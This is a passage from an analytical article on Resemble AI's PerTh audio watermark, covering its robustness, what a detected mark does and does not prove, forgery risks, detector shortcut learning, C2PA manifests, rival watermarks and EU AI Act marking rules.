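Resemble trained PerTh Multimodal on a wider range of distortions to address all four weaknesses. Meade says the new version reaches "near-100% accuracy on all internal audio metrics". Explicit marks are still much easier to lose, and Resemble hasn't tested the model on music or background sounds.

No outside test of PerTh Multimodal appears to exist, and every outside result in this section is for open PerTh. The new version's improvements are plausible, because training a watermark against a distortion usually helps it survive that distortion, but the only evidence so far is Resemble's own claims.

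### PerTh is missing from the large benchmarks

Most independent benchmarks that could check such claims leave PerTh out. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine other watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, and none survived them all. AudioMarkBench, an earlier benchmark, covers only AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark.

RAW-Bench, a 2025 benchmark focused on neural codecs, also appears to omit PerTh. Its main finding is that neural compression is the hardest test even for watermarks trained to withstand compression. Meade cites this finding as a reason for the way Resemble trained the new model.

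Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxWatermark*, included PerTh in their dataset of about 126,500 hours of audio. They wanted to know whether one general detector could spot many kinds of watermark. They trained it on six other schemes and tested it on three more, so they report no separate result for PerTh. Such a result would have measured their detector's performance, not that of PerTh's own decoder.

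### Does the mark carry over into models trained on marked speech?

For Resemble's audiobook example to work, the mark must survive training as well as editing. A speech model trained on Audible's marked catalogue would have to reproduce the mark in sentences that nobody recorded. Resemble AI says on Replicate that PerTh "persists through training on other speech synthesis models", but again gives no data.

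Researchers call this property radioactivity. Li, Hu and colleagues tested their own watermark for it in *LambdaMark* (2026). They fine-tuned three existing audio generators on 2,500 watermarked recordings, had each generator produce 100 new clips, and report that the watermark was still detectable in those clips. They didn't test PerTh, and no outside test of Resemble's claim appears to exist.

There are reasons to doubt the claim. PerTh's encoder computes a different pattern for each stretch of speech, so a model would have to learn how the pattern depends on the speech. LambdaMark shifts every recording in the same direction, which gives a model one consistent change to learn. Li and colleagues argue more generally that marks hidden as small changes to a waveform or spectrogram transfer poorly. Many recent speech generators also learn from tokens, and if a tokeniser removes most PerTh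 marks, as the 14% result suggests, these models would hardly encounter the mark in training.

Still, the claim could hold for some models. Neural networks can learn to recognise PerTh's mark. Müller and Debus (2026) found in *The Watermark Shortcut* that deepfake detectors trained on marked fakes came to rely on it. Reproducing the mark is harder than recognising it, but a generator that learns spectrograms directly might learn to reproduce some of it. The last stage of such a generator, which turns the spectrogram into sound, wouldn't necessarily destroy the mark. When Zhong and colleagues converted marked speech to a spectrogram and rebuilt it with the kind of network used for that last stage, PerTh's decoder found every mark.

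A fair test would need two versions of the same model, one trained on marked recordings and one on the unmarked originals. PerTh's decoder repeatedly reports marks in certain unmarked clips and might do the same for a particular cloned voice, so without the second version, a false alarm could be mistaken for a mark that survived training. The first version's training data should also include some unmarked recordings. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their generators on marked audio only, but Audible's catalogue might be a small part of a large training set, and the mark would then have much less influence on what the model learns.

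## What a PerTh mark proves, and how it fits with C2PA and other watermarks

Someone who finds a PerTh mark in a recording might conclude any of four things:

- The recording passed through a PerTh encoder.
- The speech is synthetic.
- Resemble AI made it.
- Nobody has altered it since.

Only the first conclusion follows from the mark. The table shows why, using three recordings and a decoder that makes no mistakes.

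| Recording | Decoder's result | Passed through an encoder? | Synthetic? | Made by Resemble? | Unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's real speech, marked by the campaign | Present | Yes | No | No | Yes, apart from the mark |
| A cloned voice from a generator without PerTh | Absent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A clone from Resemble's voice service, with the word "not" cut out later | Present | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

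The decoder returns "present" for both the real speech and the edited clone, but the correct answers in the last three columns differ between the two, so that result can't settle any of those three questions. With a real decoder, even the first conclusion is only probable, because open PerTh's decoder sometimes reports marks in unmarked audio.

### Anyone can add the mark

In January 2023, a PerTh mark was decent evidence that Resemble made a clip, because only Resemble had the encoder. The company later offered to mark other people's audio and then published the encoder, so a mark is no longer decent evidence of that. A mark found today could come from Resemble's former voice service, Chatterbox running on someone else's computer, a customer protecting genuine recordings, or anyone who downloaded the open version of PerTh.

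The mark doesn't show whether speech is synthetic, either. Resemble AI's *Imperceptible neural watermarking* describes marking content "as AI-generated or authentic", but an implicit mark can't record which. Since the public API ignores custom messages for audio, detection returns "present" for both a marked interview and a marked clone.

This makes a simple fraud possible. Suppose a reporter publishes a genuine recording of a politician discussing a bribe. An aide runs the recording through the open encoder, circulates the marked copy, and points to the decoder's result as proof that the recording is an AI fake. The reporter can produce the unmarked original, but the aide can reply that the reporter removed the mark.

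Forging other watermarks can take more work. Müller and Debus cite attacks that replace a legitimate mark with a forged one almost every time, but forging an open PerTh mark doesn't require an attack. PerTh Multimodal should be harder to forge because its encoder isn't public. However, Resemble's detection service accepts either version's mark, so a forged V1 mark is enough to get a "present" result. A careful user should check the separate confidence scores for the two versions.

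### A missing mark proves nothing

The decoder finds no mark in a genuine phone call. It also finds none in a fake from a generator that doesn't use PerTh, a fake from a copy of Chatterbox with the marking step removed, or a fake whose mark didn't survive processing.

Suppose the accountant from the earlier example has 1,000 suspicious voice messages, of which 500 are fake, and the decoder finds a PerTh mark in 100 of the fakes. Of the 900 messages with no detected mark, 400 are still fake. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a message is fake only from 50% to 44%, which isn't enough to justify approving a payment.

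A missing mark may be more informative if an organisation marks everything it releases, as Ahmed proposed for election audio. An unmarked clip of a candidate would then be unlikely to come straight from the campaign's files, but it could still be genuine, because someone in the audience might have recorded the speech on a phone.

### A mark that survives edits can't rule them out

Resemble AI wrote at launch that a watermark can "prove that the clip has not been tampered with". In the same post, it praised PerTh's mark for surviving speed changes and MP3 conversion. These two aims conflict, because a mark can only show that a clip is unaltered if altering the clip destroys the mark, and Resemble trained PerTh's mark to survive alterations.

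If someone cuts "not" out of a marked clip of a director saying "I did not approve the transfer", the rest of the sentence still carries the mark. The decoder averages its evidence across the clip, so the score should stay high. The mark doesn't record the original clip's length or words.

Insertions are easier to catch because testing the recording in pieces could expose an unmarked sentence. But the forger can run the inserted sentence or the whole edited recording through the open encoder, and then every piece carries a mark.

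### Deepfake detectors can mistake the mark for a sign of fakery

Resemble recommends using PerTh together with a deepfake detector, but the two may not provide independent evidence. Developers train detectors on synthetic speech, much of which now carries a watermark, so a detector can learn to rely on the watermark rather than the speech itself.

Müller and Debus tested this in June 2026 by training two copies of the same detector on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech. They trained one copy on the original clips and the other on the same clips after adding PerTh to all of the fake ones and none of the real ones.

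| | Trained on unmarked clips | Trained with PerTh on fakes only |
|---|---|---|
| Marked genuine recordings wrongly flagged as fake | 0.3% | 58% |
| Unmarked fakes missed | 37% | 80% |

When the fakes were watermarked and the genuine recordings weren't, the second detector had an equal error rate of 0.7% (the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes and flags genuine recordings at the same rate). A developer who tested it only on such clips would have seen no sign of the problem. Two other detector designs failed in the same way.

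The researchers also tested a commercial detector from an unnamed vendor on genuine English speech. It wrongly flagged 4% of the unmarked recordings and 13% of the same recordings with PerTh added. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of PerTh-marked speech. AudioSeal raised the rate to 7%, while WavMark didn't raise it.

With 100 clips per watermark, the increase for PerTh is nine clips. Applying all the watermarks together, including PerTh, raised the rate to only 8%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Conversely, adding a watermark to a fake did not get it past this detector, which caught nearly every fake either way. Müller is affiliated with both Resemble AI and the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC.

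The remedy is to train detectors on marked and unmarked copies of both real and fake speech, so that the mark no longer predicts whether speech is fake. When Müller and Debus trained their own detector this way, adding PerTh to real speech changed the detector's false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

Until developers do the same, a forged mark can produce misleading results from both the PerTh decoder and a detector. For the aide's marked copy of the bribery recording, the decoder would return "present" and a detector might return "fake". The results would look like two independent confirmations, even though the same added signal caused both. Marking candidates' real speeches could cause the same problem.

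### What a C2PA manifest adds

A C2PA manifest, the signed record attached to a file, can answer some of the questions that a PerTh mark can't. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, describe how it works. Suppose a company generates a voice advert and wants to label it:

1. The company's software writes a list of statements about the file, such as which program created it and that the content is AI-generated.
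2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone changes the data, and adds this to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner. A timestamping service can confirm the date.

To check the advert, a listener's software verifies the signature with the matching public key, checks who issued the certificate, and recomputes the hash. If somebody has cut a word, the new hash won't match the original.

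The manifest can therefore show whose key signed the file and the statements about it, when, and whether either has changed since, but it can't show that the statements are true.

Manifests are also fragile. A platform may strip the metadata when a user uploads the file, and a recording of the advert playing through a loudspeaker has no manifest. Even if the manifest survives, converting the file to MP3 changes the data so that it no longer matches the manifest's hash, although the speech sounds the same. Harmful edits also break the match, whereas PerTh's mark can survive both kinds of change.

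Resemble AI says its paid service adds a signed C2PA manifest to every file it watermarks, and that the watermark remains as a fallback if somebody strips the manifest. The company's Inspector tool checks both at once. For audio, most of the evidence of who issued a file and whether it has changed comes from the manifest, although the product page credits the watermark with showing both. Without the manifest, a user who checks a file with an implicit mark can learn only that the mark is present.

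If a watermark carries an identifier, software can use it to look up a lost manifest in a database. C2PA calls this a soft binding. An implicit mark has no identifier, and a busy company using 16-bit explicit marks would soon run out of unique numbers for its clips.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

In the post introducing PerTh Multimodal, Meade mentioned a March 2026 paper on conflicts between manifests and watermarks without naming it. The description fits the paper by Nemecek and colleagues, who tested the problem on images.

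Nemecek and colleagues created what they call "authenticated fakes". They generated 500 images with an AI model, gave each one a watermark indicating that it was AI-generated, and then signed the images with manifests that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. C2PA's rules allow this because they don't require signers to disclose that content is synthetic. The signature was valid and the watermark was readable, so each check passed on its own, even though the manifest didn't mention that the image was AI-generated.

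They propose comparing the two results and flagging any contradiction. This check correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including those they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. They signed the manifests with self-issued certificates, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a fraudster could get a certificate that other people's software trusts.

Nemecek and colleagues show that manifests and watermarks can contradict each other even when used as complementary layers, because each is checked without reference to the other. Meade concluded instead that the conflict arises when people treat the two as competitors and that using them as complementary layers avoids it, which isn't what the paper found. Resemble's Inspector reads both layers, so it could compare them, but Resemble doesn't say whether it warns users about contradictions.

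The comparison works when a watermark means "AI-generated", so it would also be harder with PerTh. A newspaper might put a PerTh mark on a genuine interview and sign an honest manifest for it, and the simple rule would wrongly call that interview an authenticated fake.

### How PerTh compares with AudioSeal and SynthID

PerTh's best-known rivals are Meta's AudioSeal, which is open, and Google's SynthID, which Google shares with selected partners.

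| | PerTh | AudioSeal | SynthID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add a mark | Anyone (open PerTh) or paying customers (PerTh Multimodal) | Anyone | Google and its partners |
| Message in audio | None in open PerTh, 16 bits in PerTh Multimodal | Optional, 16 bits | Size unclear |
| Who can check a mark | Anyone (open PerTh) or users of Resemble's service | Anyone | Anyone, through the right company's website |
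| Known users | Chatterbox, Resemble's former voice service | Meta's audio demos | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao, ElevenLabs |

AudioSeal has the same forgery problem as open PerTh, because anyone can run its public encoder. But it is better suited than open PerTh to finding a marked sentence inside a genuine call, because it was designed to judge every sample of a recording separately (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024, *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*).

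SynthID has by far the widest adoption. Google said in May 2025 that it had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. That total covers every medium, not only speech. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its detection website to everyone. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site detects marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

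The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs adopted SynthID in June 2026. It began with speech generated by free users and planned to cover all its audio products during July. The announcement, Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, states that nobody can copy the mark onto audio that ElevenLabs didn't generate. It includes no test data, but if the claim is right, the mark is much better evidence of origin than an open PerTh mark. At the least, a forger can't simply download the encoder. (Later versions of the company's help pages refer only to a "watermark" and no longer name SynthID, without giving a reason.)

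A missing SynthID mark is no more informative than a missing PerTh mark. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* confirms that none of the company's audio from before June 2026 carries one.

### One system's decoder can't read another's mark

A PerTh decoder looks for the pattern that PerTh's encoder learned to write, so it can't be expected to recognise an AudioSeal or SynthID mark. Even a SynthID detector may miss SynthID marks from another company. ElevenLabs says its detector can't find those from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI.

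Resemble advertises that its paid service reads SynthID marks as well as PerTh marks. It doesn't explain how, but the service would need a separate decoder or access to someone else's. The claim probably doesn't cover every SynthID mark, since ElevenLabs' *Will watermarks cause my content to be flagged, downranked, or demonetized* says no other platform can currently detect ElevenLabs' watermarks.

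The accountant with a suspicious voice message would therefore have to try several detectors, and each additional detector raises the chance of a false alarm. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips, and their mistakes are independent, about 5% of unmarked clips will trigger at least one.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems launched before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply.

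The law doesn't name a technology. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Companies that sign it and generate audio generally have to do the following:

- They attach digitally signed metadata recording that the audio is AI-generated, and they also add an imperceptible watermark.
- They provide a free way to check for both. (Smaller companies may charge heavy users.)
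- They test their marking against ordinary processing, such as compression, pitch shifting and re-recording through a loudspeaker, and against deliberate attacks, such as copying a mark onto other content.
- By 2 February 2027, they make their watermark detectors work with other companies' systems. One option is a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

The code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. A company that doesn't sign must convince regulators that its own approach is good enough.

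PerTh could supply the watermark half of this package. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for the other half. A provider can buy both from a supplier such as Resemble but remains legally responsible for the result.

Resemble claims on its product page that its C2PA manifest "satisfies EU AI Act Article 50", but in another passage it more cautiously calls the product "compliance-oriented". These are the company's own assessments, and it cites no regulator's approval.

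Some of Meade's arguments for compliance don't match the code. Meade says that support for ONNX, a format for running neural networks on different devices, "handles interoperability". In the code, interoperability means detecting marks across different companies' systems, and ONNX doesn't enable one company's decoder to read another's marks. Meade also cites the table of 16-bit thresholds as evidence of reliability, but its figures appear to be calculated, and the code calls for error rates from tests on varied samples.

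Under the code, a provider's detector must also let people check whether that provider's system generated the content. PerTh's implicit audio mark is the same for every customer, so it can't show this on its own. The code judges all the layers together, so a signed manifest could identify the provider while it stays attached. If a platform strips the manifest, the provider would need a working explicit mark or a custom model of its own.
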